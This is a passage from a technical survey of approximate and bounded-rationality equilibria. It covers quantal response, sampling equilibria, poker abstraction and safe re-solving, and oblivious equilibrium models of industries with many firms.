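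The best answer to the objection is to estimate λ in one game and use it to predict behavior in another. Goeree and colleagues describe a pricing experiment in which two sellers each name a price from 60 to 160. The seller with the lower price sells one unit, while the other must match that price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Undercutting is always profitable, so the Nash price is 60 regardless of the fraction. The researchers predicted average prices using λ = 0.12, which they had estimated from a different game.

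| Dearer seller's sales | Nash price | Predicted average price | Observed average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 60 | 78 | 68 |
| 0.8 units | 60 | 128 | 121 |

When the higher-priced seller loses little, setting a high price is a minor mistake. If some sellers make it, others have less reason to cut their prices, and the errors reinforce each other until the average price is twice the Nash price. No one adjusted λ to get this result, so it is much stronger evidence than a close fit obtained by adjusting it.

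However, it worked with people from the same pool, under the same system of random matching. Goeree and colleagues concede that there is no reason to expect λ to be the same for different people and payments. Their 2002 estimates support this. Across three sets of experiments, estimated risk aversion stayed between 0.42 and 0.44, while the size of the errors varied fifteenfold.

The requirement that players know each other's error rates is also demanding. One experimentalist told Goeree and his co-authors, "I like the QR but not the E," meaning quantal response but not equilibrium. In the pricing game with strong competition, prices began at about 88, where a level-k player would set them, and fell only as people gained experience. The equilibrium suits players who have met the same situation many times, which in chess happens only in the first few moves.

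### Players who try each action once

In *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) attribute players' errors to limited knowledge. Players may not know how the game works. Each new player tries every action once, against opponents drawn at random from the population, and then adopts the one that did best. In equilibrium, the share of new players who settle on each action equals the share of the population already using it.

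Suppose action A pays 2 against A and 4 against B, and action B pays 3 against A and 1 against B. A newcomer prefers A after meeting a B-player while trying A, since 4 beats anything B can pay. A also wins if the newcomer meets an A-player while trying A and a B-player while trying B. If a share x of the population plays A, then

x = (1 − x) + x(1 − x),

which gives x ≈ 62%. The Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same mixture has A at 75%.

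When players try each action once, only the ranking of the results matters, not their size. In the sampling equilibrium of Ochs's game, Row plays Up about 56% of the time and Column plays Left about 44%. These frequencies would be the same if the prize were 4 instead of 9.

Sampling can lead players to choose an action that is worse whatever the others do. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, two people each own two books and separately decide how many to give to the other. They value each of their own books at 1 and each of the other's at 3. Keeping both is always better, and one equilibrium is for everyone to do so. In another, people give away one book 28% of the time and two books 20% of the time. Someone whose partner happened to be generous when they tried giving a book away concludes that giving is better. A logit player would also sometimes give books away, but would know that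 keeping both was better.

As players try each action more and more times, the limit of their equilibria is always a Nash equilibrium. More sampling doesn't necessarily help them. In another example, the top action is never worse than the bottom one, but both players earn nothing if they both choose it. Players who try each action once choose the top one 59% of the time and earn something on average, while those who sample many times nearly always choose it and earn almost nothing.

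Osborne and Rubinstein also show that in a long centipede game their players almost never stop immediately, because they choose to stop only if every other plan happened to turn out badly when they tried it. Osborne and Rubinstein admit that this makes sense only if players don't understand the structure of the game. The model is harder still to apply to larger games, because even Leduc hold'em has far too many strategies for anyone to try each one once.

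### Computing the equilibrium of a larger game

The older way to compute a logit equilibrium starts at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and follows the solution as λ rises. Bland and Turocy report that most of the computing time goes to calculating how each strategy's payoff changes with the probability of every other strategy. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, avoid listing every strategy by using sequences of moves to follow the path, the same technique that made poker games manageable for linear programming.

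Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, developed for two-player zero-sum games, has both players repeatedly adjust their probabilities. The new probability of action a is proportional to

[P(a) × M(a)^(αη) × exp(η × q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

P(a) is the current probability of action a, and q(a) is the action's current value against the opponent. The step size η sets how far the player moves in each update. Each update also pulls the player toward a fixed strategy M, called the magnet, with strength α. If the magnet gives every action an equal chance, the probabilities stop changing only when P(a) is proportional to exp(q(a)/α), which is the logit formula with λ = 1/α.

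Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, α is 1 and η is 0.5. The probability of the better action starts at 50%, rises to 58%, 64% and 67% over the first three steps, and approaches the logit value of 73%. In a real game the values also shift as the opponent adjusts, so the steps must be small. Sokota and colleagues prove that if η is at most α/L², where L reflects the size of the payoffs, the remaining distance to equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step. Without the magnet, a standard method of this kind goes round in circles or drifts away. But equilibria with little error need a weak magnet, and by this guarantee, halving α roughly quadruples the number of steps.

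The proof covers games in which each player chooses once, and sequential games if the updates work on whole sequences of moves. In large programs, it is easier to update each information set separately. This version reached the 1998 form of the equilibrium in tests, but there is no proof that it always will. The largest test game had only 9,300 unfinished positions. The method was competitive at approaching Nash equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimization, the self-play technique behind the strongest poker programs. Sokota and colleagues also used it to train neural networks on two larger games with hidden moves, which reduced the networks' estimated exploitability.

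### Playing against someone who makes mistakes

A Nash strategy is safe in a zero-sum game, but it may win very little from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move equally often only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. A natural improvement is to predict the opponent's errors with the logit formula and best-respond to them, but this can also fail.

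Suppose Ann chooses Trap or Wait, and Bob chooses Safe or Risky. With Trap, Ann wins 10 from Bob if he chose Risky and nothing if he chose Safe. With Wait, she loses 0.1 to Bob either way. Trap is better for Ann whatever Bob does. But if she always plays it, Bob loses 10 by choosing Risky, so with λ = 1 he chooses it about once in 22,000 games, and Ann earns about 0.0005 per game.

If Ann plays Trap only 13% of the time, Bob loses just 1.3 on average by choosing Risky, and he chooses it 21% of the time. Ann then earns about 0.19 per game, about 400 times as much as with her equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy does badly because Bob would lose so much by choosing Risky that he stops choosing it.

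Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, study both ways of playing. In what they call a quantal Nash equilibrium, the rational player best-responds to the other's error-prone play, as Ann does by always choosing Trap. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, she commits to the strategy that earns her the most after the opponent learns it and responds with the usual errors. They prove that the rational player can earn less in a quantal Nash equilibrium than by playing an ordinary Nash strategy against the same opponent, although she usually earned more in their experiments.

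Committing does at least as well by definition, but Ann has to know Bob's λ, and Bob has to notice how often she sets the trap. He can't do that in a single game, so Ann should play Trap. The best commitment is also NP-hard to find in sequential games with hidden information, even zero-sum ones. Milec and colleagues therefore tested faster approximate methods on four types of game with up to 100 million positions. One variant of counterfactual regret minimization won more from error-prone opponents than both the Nash strategy and the quantal Nash equilibrium, and it was less exploitable than the quantal Nash equilibrium. Some exposure is hard to avoid. If Bob never errs, Ann's 13% strategy loses her about 0.09 per game, while always playing Trap would lose her nothing.

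## Players who solve a simplified version of the game

Poker players rarely think about every hand separately. They group hands into categories such as "a big pair" or "a flush draw" and play the hands in each group much alike, just as a firm with many rivals may follow an industry average instead of every competitor. Abstraction turns this habit into a procedure for building a smaller game, which the player then solves. Unlike a player with limited lookahead, this player reasons all the way to the end, but in a game that only approximates the real one.

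### Grouping hands and dropping bets

In Texas hold'em each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear between the betting rounds, first three, then one, then one. A player can hold 1,326 different pairs of private cards. The suits are interchangeable before any public cards appear, so a player loses nothing by treating these pairs as 169 hands. This kind of merging doesn't simplify the game enough. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,428,287,420 combinations of private and public cards in the last round, even after merging those that differ only in their suits.

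Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, describe a common way to merge hands that are merely similar. Hand strength is the chance of beating a random opposing hand. Averaged over the cards to come, it is 0.5 both for a hand that has an even chance whatever cards appear and for one that is unbeatable half the time and worthless otherwise. Squaring the strength before averaging separates them, giving the steady hand 0.25 and the other 0.5. Bard and co-workers rank the hands by this score, divide the ranking into five equal groups, or buckets, and split every bucket again in each later round. This reduces limit hold'em from 3.19 × 10^14 information sets to 3.6 million, or to about 119 million with 12 buckets per round.

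Scoring hands this way requires a program that can already evaluate them, which many games lack. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) had a language model read a description of the game, propose features such as closeness to the best possible hand, and score each hand on them. A standard clustering method then grouped the hands into buckets. In two late positions from no-limit hold'em, the resulting strategies were up to 62% less exploitable than strategies based on average hand strength. Because language models are trained on a lot of text about poker, Li and Huang also tested the method on a betting game they invented about rovers on unknown terrain, where it beat a simple ranking of the rovers at every number of buckets.

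In no-limit poker players can bet any amount, so abstraction also drops moves. A program might keep only a bet equal to the pot and a bet of all its chips. It then has to translate any other bet the opponent makes into one of these. Andrew Gilpin and co-workers, who entered a program in the 2007 computer poker competition, chose the closest bet by ratio. If the program keeps bets of 100 and 400, it treats 150 as 100, since 150/100 is smaller than 400/150, and it treats 250 as 400. From then on the program's figure for the pot is wrong, and an opponent can cause this error deliberately by betting amounts that the program has to translate.

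### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimization, the self-play technique mentioned earlier, finds an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game. The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the player's current mixture of actions. At each information set the program keeps a running total R(a) for every action a, and after each round of self-play it updates

R(a) ← R(a) + w × [v(a) − v(mixture)].

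Here v is the average payoff and w is the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to this information set. The program then chooses each action in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero:

P(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(b), 0).

Suppose Bob again holds the queen in Kuhn poker and faces a bet. Folding loses 1, and calling wins or loses 2. Bob starts by calling half the time, and Ann starts by betting with everything. Calling then earns 0 on average and Bob's mixture earns −0.5, so his totals are +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding. In the next round he always calls.

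If Ann now stops bluffing, every call loses 2, and Bob's regret for not folding is 1. But he faces a bet only half as often, so that regret counts as 0.5 and raises the total for folding to 0. The total for calling is still 0.5, so he calls again. A popular variant resets negative totals to zero after every round. With it, both totals would now be 0.5, and Bob would already be calling and folding equally often again. Bowling and colleagues used this faster variant for limit hold'em.

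Individual strategies may keep swinging like Bob's, but their averages settle down. If neither player could have earned over r more per round by using one fixed strategy throughout, their average strategies form an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon at most 2r. The proof requires a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, where players never forget what they knew or did.

To use the smaller game's solution in the real game, the program finds the bucket containing its hand and plays with that bucket's probabilities. If several real bets correspond to one bet in the smaller game, their probabilities must add up to the probability of that bet. Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, call a strategy constructed this way a lifted strategy.

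### Why a finer game can give a worse strategy

Poker researchers long assumed that a finer abstraction would produce a stronger strategy. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption on Leduc hold'em, where they could measure exploitability exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player holds one private card, and one public card appears after the first betting round. In the simplified versions, players see only whether the public card matches their own.

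| Private cards the player can tell apart | Private cards the opponent can tell apart | Exploitability (thousandths of a small bet per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 756 |
| King from the rest | King from the rest | 272 |
| All three | All three | 360 |
| None | Opponent plays the full game | 219 |
| King from the rest | Opponent plays the full game | 69 |
| All three | Opponent plays the full game | 55 |

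Letting both players tell the jack from the queen raised exploitability from 272 to 360. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of this finer game scored 358, so the choice of equilibrium doesn't explain the increase. In a no-limit version of the game, adding a pot-sized bet when all-in had been the only bet also raised exploitability, from 238 to 373.

In a one-person problem, a finer view cannot hurt a player who forgets nothing and solves the problem exactly. The player can still choose any plan that was available before and judges every plan by its real payoffs, so the best plan is at least as good as before. When there is an opponent, however, the player judges plans by how they do against a simplified opponent, who lacks some of the real opponent's replies.

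A small zero-sum game used by Waugh and co-workers shows how this goes wrong. The numbers are Ann's payoffs.

| | Bob plays a | Bob plays b | Bob plays c | Bob plays d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Top | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Ann plays Bottom | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, Ann should play Bottom with probability 8/9, which guarantees her an expected payoff of 5⅓. Suppose the abstraction gives Bob only a and b. Any strategy that plays Bottom with probability at least 5/8 is then an equilibrium strategy for Ann, and even the worst of these guarantees her 3.75 in the full game. If the abstraction also gives Bob c, Ann's only equilibrium strategy plays Bottom with probability 6/11. This guarantees her 3.27 in the full game, because Bob can reply with d. Ann plays Bottom less often in this abstraction because Bob can punish it with c but cannot use d, the reply that Bottom guards against.

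Giving Ann herself more options in the simplified game can hurt her even more. If that game has only Bottom for Ann and only c for Bob, she plays Bottom, which guarantees her at least 5 in the full game. If it also includes Top, she always plays Top, because Top earns 8 against c and Bottom earns only 5. In the full game, Bob then replies with d and she gets 0.

Waugh and co-workers proved that the problem disappears if the opponent plays the full game. Ann then maximises her worst case over all of Bob's real strategies, and giving her more options cannot lower that maximum. The last three rows of the Leduc table follow this rule. The drawback is that Bob's half of the game stays at full size.

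Bard and colleagues found the same reversals in real limit hold'em. They computed 12 strategies and played each pairing for 200 million games. The results below are averages against the nine strategies they computed with both players' hands grouped into buckets.

| Player's buckets per round | Opponent's buckets per round | Exploitability (thousandths of a big blind per game) | Average result against the nine strategies |
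|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 317 | −16 |
| 12 | 12 | 289 | +16 |
| 5 | 12 | 234 | −20 |
| 12 | 5 | 436 | +19 |
| 12 | No buckets | 87 | −12 |

Increasing the number of buckets from 5 to 12 for both players reduced exploitability, but increasing it only for the opponent reduced exploitability further. The most exploitable strategy in the table also won the most. A strategy computed against a crude opponent is good at beating crude play, and most of the nine rivals were crude. The least exploitable strategy lost slightly to the five-bucket one. The best abstraction therefore depends on the opponent.

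Using fewer groups, or buckets, can also help a player learn about a particular opponent. Bard and co-workers modelled an opponent who used 8 buckets. After 10,000 or 100,000 observed hands, a player using a 5-bucket model of this opponent won more than a player using the correct 8-bucket model, because each of the 5 buckets held more data. The 8-bucket model caught up at a million hands and was ahead at ten million.

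### Error bounds and what they require

Kroer and Sandholm showed how bad the lifted strategy can be. They proved that an epsilon-equilibrium of the smaller game gives an epsilon-equilibrium of the original. The new epsilon is the old one plus terms for the differences between the two games in payoffs and in the chance of reaching each position. The result holds for any number of players, and its breakdown of the error is exact. But some of the terms depend on the strategies themselves, including a best response in the original game, so a designer cannot use the result to decide in advance which hands to merge.

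Bounds that a designer can calculate beforehand need stronger assumptions. It is natural to require that merged situations have similar payoffs and similar probabilities for future cards. But players must also have passed through matching information sets and taken matching actions to reach outcomes that the abstraction treats as the same. Kroer and Sandholm concede that the best practical methods for poker don't meet this condition.

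They show why a condition like this is necessary with the following game. A coin lands heads or tails, and both players see it. Ann says Left or Right, and Bob then decides whether she gets 100 dollars or nothing. Bob earns one cent for paying her if she said Left after heads or Right after tails, and one cent for refusing her otherwise. Ann can therefore get the 100 dollars every time. An abstraction that merges heads and tails changes no payoff by more than a cent, but Ann can no longer match her answer to the coin, so she gets 50 dollars on average. The abstraction fails because Bob responds differently after heads than after tails, even though the payoffs are almost the same. The same danger exists in poker when two hands are equally strong but the opponent would play differently against them.

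### Forgetting on purpose

With perfect recall, a program that uses 12 buckets in each of four rounds tracks 12^4 = 20,736 bucket histories in the last round. It has only 12 buckets for the current hand within each earlier history, so it stores a lot of information about its past hands and little about its current one. If it discards the earlier buckets, it can use all 20,736 buckets to describe the current hand. Researchers call this imperfect recall, and the leading poker programs adopted it.

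Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* that methods that forget everything that came before and look only at present and future chances of winning have a limit that extra memory cannot remove, because they cannot separate two hands whose chances are the same. In the last round of hold'em, this leaves at most 20,687 groups for the 2.4 billion combinations. A hand that was strong all along may fall in the same group as one that became strong only with the last card, although the player's earlier cards and bets would have distinguished them.

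The *KrwEmd* method, from the same group of researchers, describes a hand by its chances of winning, tying and losing in the current round and in earlier ones. The distance between two hands is the amount of probability that has to move to make their chances equal, and a shift from losing to winning counts twice as much as one from losing to tying. In a simplified hold'em with 40 cards and three rounds, the method produced less exploitable strategies than two standard methods that ignore earlier rounds, using the same number of groups of hands. It did best when recent rounds counted much more than early ones. Nobody has yet measured the gain in full no-limit hold'em.

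Forgetting also breaks the theory. An equilibrium may no longer exist, finding one is NP-hard, and regret minimization loses its general guarantee. Even a player with no opponent is in difficulty. In an example from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, a player faces the same choice three times, to stop or continue, and cannot tell whether it has come up before. Stopping at the third choice pays 10, continuing past it pays 1, and stopping earlier pays nothing. If the player continues with probability c each time, the expected payoff is

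10c²(1 − c) + c³.

Always stopping earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, but continuing about 74% of the time earns 1.83 on average. So a forgetful player may need to randomise even when nobody is trying to predict their moves.

Tewolde and co-workers tried several methods on 61 such one-player problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer finished only 28%. Regret matching, the update rule above, achieved or tied for the best payoff on about 70%, compared with 44% for ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that improves the payoff. These fast methods stop when no small change helps, and in specially built examples the resulting strategy can be far worse than the best one. In these problems the player truly cannot remember, whereas a poker program that uses an abstraction forgets by design, and its simplified game stays close to one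 with perfect recall. The results are therefore encouraging for poker, but they don't show how much a program loses by forgetting.

### Mixing over a short list of plans

Merging situations shortens each plan, but an equilibrium may still mix an enormous number of plans. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that players can get by with a short list. Suppose two players have n strategies each and payoffs run from 0 to 1. For every ε above 0 and every whole number k with

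k ≥ 12 ln n / ε²,

there is an epsilon-equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a list of k strategies, with equal chances and repeats allowed. With a million strategies and ε = 0.1, the list has about 16,600 entries. Both players also earn within ε of their payoffs in an exact equilibrium.

The proof takes an exact equilibrium and draws k strategies at random from each player's mixture. A large sample earns nearly the same as the mixture against any given reply. The chance that some reply does much better falls exponentially as k grows, so the list only has to grow with the logarithm of n. With a million strategies, the chance of a bad sample is below 1% by the bound in the proof.

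This shows that short lists exist, but drawing the sample requires already having the equilibrium. Without it, Lipton and co-workers try every pair of lists, and for a million strategies the number of pairs has more than 70,000 digits. When the number of strategies is large, their search is still much faster than one whose time grows exponentially with that number. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium on an even shorter list can be hard when one is known to exist.

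The length of the list also depends heavily on ε. In Leduc hold'em, which has 10^86 strategies, a list of only about 240,000 is enough for ε = 0.1. But that ε lets a player fall short of a best response by a tenth of the payoff range, or 2.6 chips a hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 1. Cutting ε to 0.01 makes the list a hundred times as long. For ε = 0.5, two strategies each are enough. Ann picks any strategy, Bob plays a best response to it, and Ann then mixes her first strategy equally with a best response to Bob's. According to Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*, no method can guarantee an ε below 0.5 unless it considers lists with more than log n strategies.

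### Re-solving during play

As a poker hand goes on, fewer continuations remain, so a program can analyze them in more detail. The program first solves a coarse version of the whole game, which gives a "blueprint" strategy. During play it then solves a finer version of the part it has reached. Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, worked this way.

Solving one part of a poker game on its own can make a player easier to exploit. Suppose that in Kuhn poker Ann's blueprint is to bet with every king and one jack in three. Bob holds the queen, and his blueprint is to call a third of the time. He now recalculates his reply to a bet. As in the earlier example, calling and folding lose him the same amount on average against this mix of bets, so always folding looks as good as calling. But if he always folds the queen, Ann should bluff with every jack. Bob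 still calls with every king, but a bluff would lose her 0.5 on average, instead of the 1 it loses against his blueprint.

Safe re-solving adds a choice for the opponent at the start of the new calculation. For each hand she might hold, Ann can take the average payoff that the blueprint gives her or play on against Bob's new strategy. If no hand gains by playing on, Bob's new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Always folding fails this test, because with the jack Ann would rather play on. Kroer and Sandholm, in their paper on limited lookahead, describe a refinement in which the program can risk up to the amount the opponent has already lost through earlier mistakes, which gives it more strategies to choose from.

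Programs can also re-solve without searching to the end of the game, but they need a substitute for a chess program's evaluation function, because the value of a poker position depends on the players' strategies. DeepStack, another 2017 program, used a neural network trained on a huge number of solved situations, each including the players' beliefs about each other's cards. Pluribus, which played six-player poker in 2019, let every player choose among several ready-made ways of playing on from the point where its search stopped. This kept it from overrating plans that work against only one continuation. In two-player zero-sum games, this approach leads to a Nash equilibrium as the number of continuations grows.

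The safety argument relies on the game having two players, so that whatever one gains the other loses. With three players, value can move between the opponents. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) give an example in which Ann's new move takes 1 from Bob and gives it to Charles, leaving Ann no worse off. Bob could avoid his loss by changing his own move, so the three are no longer in equilibrium. Checking Bob's best reply alone would miss this because it only restores his original payoff, so the check must also include Charles's payoff, which has risen.

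Li and Huang measure safety by the gap, which is the most any single player could gain by changing strategy alone. They prove that re-solving raises the gap by at most the sum of four amounts:

- what the re-solving player could already have gained in this part of the game by playing it better than the blueprint
- what the opponents can gain there beyond their blueprint payoffs
- an allowance for changes in the players' total payoff, which is zero in poker if the house takes no cut
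- the error left in the re-solving player's calculation

A program can calculate this sum after re-solving and go back to the blueprint if it is too large. In three-player Kuhn poker, unchecked re-solving raised the gap by more than a small tolerance in 80% of cases, and the method with the extra choice for opponents did so in 29%. In three-player Leduc hold'em, the rates were 12% and 2%. Li and Huang's check caught every harmful change, but it rejected 14% of the standard method's changes in Leduc and 59% in Kuhn poker. With six players, the check took 27 seconds and the re-solving took 170 minutes. Kuhn and Leduc are tiny next to the game Pluribus plays, and Pluribus re-solves without such a guarantee.

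## Firms with too many rivals to track

A firm with many competitors faces much the same difficulty as a poker player, and it can also treat different situations as the same. Economists usually study such firms with a model that Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes published in 1995, in which competing firms invest, enter the market and leave it over many years. Economists have applied the model to subjects such as mergers, advertising and environmental rules.

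### Planning around every rival

Each firm in the model has a level, a whole number that may stand for the quality of its product, its productivity or its capacity. Its profit in each period depends on its own level and on how many rivals are at each level. The firm also receives an offer for its business, which only it knows about, and can accept it and leave the market. If it stays, it decides how much to invest. Investment makes a higher level more likely in the next period, but the result is partly random, and the level can also fall. New firms can join by paying an entry cost.

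If a firm is at level x and s lists the number of rivals at each level, the firm is worth

V(x, s) = π(x, s) + E max{φ, max over ι of [−dι + β E V(x′, s′)]}.

Here π is the current profit, φ is the offer for the business, ι is the amount invested and d is the cost per unit of investment. E is the average over whatever is uncertain. The next period's levels are x′ and s′, and β, which is below 1, discounts later profits. The firm sells if φ is more than it expects to earn by staying.

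In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each firm's strategy depends only on the current levels and is a best response to the others' strategies whatever those levels are. Since past behaviour doesn't matter in itself, this definition excludes most of the punishments that sustain cooperation in repeated games, such as the grim trigger. New firms enter until their expected profits only just cover the entry cost.

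With 20 firms and 10 levels, there are 10^20 ways to assign firms to levels. A firm needs to know only how many rivals are at each level, not which ones, and 19 rivals can be spread over 10 levels in

28! / (19! × 9!) = 6,906,900

ways. Multiplying by the firm's own 10 possible levels gives about 69 million situations, and its strategy needs a decision for each. With 40 levels, storing the strategy would take more than 20 million gigabytes, according to Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*. They point out that most industries have more than 20 firms.

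### Watching only the average

Weintraub and his co-authors proposed that a firm consider only its own level and the long-run average state of the industry. A firm with 10 possible levels then faces 10 situations, however many rivals it has. Its value is

Ṽ(x) = π(x, s̃) + E max{φ, max over ι of [−dι + β E Ṽ(x′)]},

where s̃ is the average number of firms at each level. In an oblivious equilibrium, every firm's strategy is the best one for this simplified problem, new firms expect to break even, and s̃ is the average that the firms' own decisions produce.

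The average number of firms at a level equals the number of new firms per period times the average time a firm spends at that level. If two firms enter each year and firms spend an average of three years at level 5, there are six firms at level 5 on average. A computer can therefore find the equilibrium by guessing an entry rate, working out the best strategy and the resulting average, and repeating until the strategy is the best one given the average it produces. It raises the entry rate if new firms would make a profit and lowers it if they would make a loss. In the tests in *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2010), this never took more than 30 seconds.

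### When the average is enough

Suppose an upgrade costs a firm 9. The upgrade earns the firm 10 when it has its usual number of rivals, and proportionally less when it has more. An oblivious firm always upgrades, which is a mistake whenever it has over 11% more rivals than usual. In the 2008 model, the number of firms varies randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. With 100 rivals on average, the standard deviation is 10, so the firm makes the mistake about one time in eight and usually loses less than 1. With 10,000 rivals, the standard deviation is only 100, so the mistake practically never happens.

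The result changes if one rival is a giant. Suppose an upgrade pays 16 when the giant is weak and 4 when it is strong, with each equally common. The average is still 10, so an oblivious firm always upgrades and gains an average of 1 after paying the upgrade's cost. A firm that watches the giant upgrades only when the giant is weak and gains an average of 3.5 after that cost. Adding thousands of small rivals doesn't help the oblivious firm, because the changes in the giant's strength do not average out.

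Weintraub and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They measure the error by how much a firm could gain if it alone switched to the best strategy that tracks every rival, averaged over the states the industry passes through. This is epsilon-equilibrium with an average in place of a guarantee for every situation, since an oblivious firm may do badly when the industry is far from normal. The error shrinks to zero as the market grows, provided that very large firms are rare enough. For each level x, let g(x) be the largest relative change in any firm's profit that a small change in the share of firms at level x can cause. Then for every ε above 0 there must be a level z such that, in markets of every size,

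E[g(x̃), counted only if x̃ > z] ≤ ε,

where x̃ is the level of a firm picked at random. Having many firms isn't enough. Software has many, but a firm that ignored Microsoft would plan badly.

The theorem also requires each firm's luck to be independent of the others'. A recession hits every firm at once, so its effects don't average out either. In the 2010 paper, firms that face shared shocks also keep track of them.

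The condition on large firms concerns the outcome of competition, which an economist may not know in advance. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, looked for conditions on the industry itself. If each improvement in quality adds less profit than the last, firms have little reason to keep growing, the market stays divided among many small firms, and a firm loses little by ignoring individual rivals. If large firms gain more from growing than small ones do, as can happen where firms become more efficient by producing more, the market may become concentrated and the approximation is likely to fail.

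### How large the error is

The theorem does not show how many firms are enough, so the 2010 paper calculates an upper limit on the error for two industries, as a percentage of a firm's value. In one industry, buyers cared little about quality, and moving from quality level 10 to 20 raised profit by 7%. In the other, buyers cared more, the same move raised profit by 40%, and investment was more expensive. The table shows roughly how many firms it took to bring the limit down to 2%.

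| Entry and exit | Quality matters little | Quality matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new firms varies at random | 250 | 700 |
| Number of new firms is nearly constant | 125 | 350 |
| No entry or exit | 5 or fewer | 20 |

Much of the error therefore comes from swings in the number of firms, not from changes in their quality.

Weintraub and colleagues also compared oblivious equilibrium with exact Markov perfect equilibrium. They used only four firms, with no entry or exit and 15 levels, because they had to compute many exact equilibria and the methods of the time could handle at most 5 to 10 firms. In five industries with low investment costs, average investment was within 2.2% of the exact result, even where the calculated error bound was as high as 31%.

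In five other cases, where investment was expensive, oblivious firms invested between 4% and 21% less than firms that tracked each other. Yet no firm could have raised its value by more than about 0.3% by tracking its rivals. Oblivious equilibrium can therefore underestimate investment by about a fifth even when each firm loses almost nothing by ignoring its rivals.

### Following a few rivals or a few totals

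In *Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries*, Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub (2015) model each firm as tracking only its own level and the dominant firms. They found in computations that this approach generally works well in highly concentrated markets.

In a moment-based Markov equilibrium, firms also track a few summary figures for the rest of the industry, such as the number of firms or their total capacity. For a firm with 19 rivals and 10 levels, these shortcuts greatly reduce the number of situations to consider.

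| What the firm tracks besides its own level | Situations |
|---|---|
| The number of rivals at each level | 69,069,000 |
| The sum of its rivals' levels | 1,720 |
| The levels of two dominant rivals | 1,000 |
| Nothing | 10 |

A total leaves out information about how an industry will develop. Ten firms with a capacity of 10 each have the same total as one firm with 91 and nine with 1, but the two industries will probably develop differently. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes how Ifrach and Weintraub handle this. They simulate the industry, record what happens on average after each combination of a firm's own level and the summary figures, and work out the best strategies given those averages. They repeat this with the new strategies until nothing changes.

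Farias, Ifrach and Weintraub (2012), in *A Framework for Dynamic Oligopoly in Concentrated Industries*, found in their computations that small firms together make dominant firms behave more competitively. An economist who left the small firms out might therefore misjudge the effect of a policy change.

Summary figures have less theoretical support than oblivious equilibrium. Weintraub and colleagues considered them for their 2008 paper but could not prove that the resulting behaviour would be close to a Markov perfect equilibrium.

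### Beliefs that are right where firms have experience

The models so far assume that firms could observe their rivals' levels if they wanted to, but often they can't. A timber company with a lot of uncut wood has less reason to bid for more, but its competitors don't know how much it has. Its past bids offer clues, so the whole history of the auctions becomes relevant. In a conventional equilibrium, firms would have to keep revising the probabilities they attach to everything they can't observe about their rivals.

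Fershtman and Pakes (2012), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, proposed experience-based equilibrium to avoid this. Each firm has an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation it can recognise. The equilibrium has three requirements:

- The industry stays within a set of situations that it visits again and again.
- In those situations, each firm chooses the action with the highest estimate.
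- The estimates for the chosen actions match what those actions really earn on average.

Estimates for other actions and for situations that don't recur can be wrong, provided they don't lead the firm to change its behaviour. A firm that mistakenly expects a price cut to start a price war will never cut its prices, so it never learns that it was wrong. These weaker requirements therefore allow more equilibria. Fershtman and Pakes also describe a stricter version in which firms correctly judge the actions they didn't take, as long as those actions lead to situations that recur.

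A computer can find such an equilibrium by trial and error. It repeatedly plays the action with the highest estimated value and adjusts that estimate towards the result. It never has to compute what firms believe about their rivals' private information, and it spends its time on situations that come up in play.

Situations can recur only if there are finitely many of them. This holds if all private information is revealed from time to time, or if firms remember only a limited number of past periods. Asker and co-workers used the first assumption in a model of repeated auctions. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, Asker's team varied how often bidders' information was revealed and found that sharing it, even when it was strategically important, could make society as a whole better off.

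### Do firms reason like this?

Economists have used oblivious equilibrium to study research spending in the Korean electric motor industry and the effects of restricting cigarette advertising. Weintraub and colleagues say that neither study would have been possible with exact Markov perfect equilibrium. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but it shows little about how managers think. When the approximation is accurate, oblivious firms behave almost identically to firms that track every rival, so researchers cannot tell them apart from data on their behaviour.

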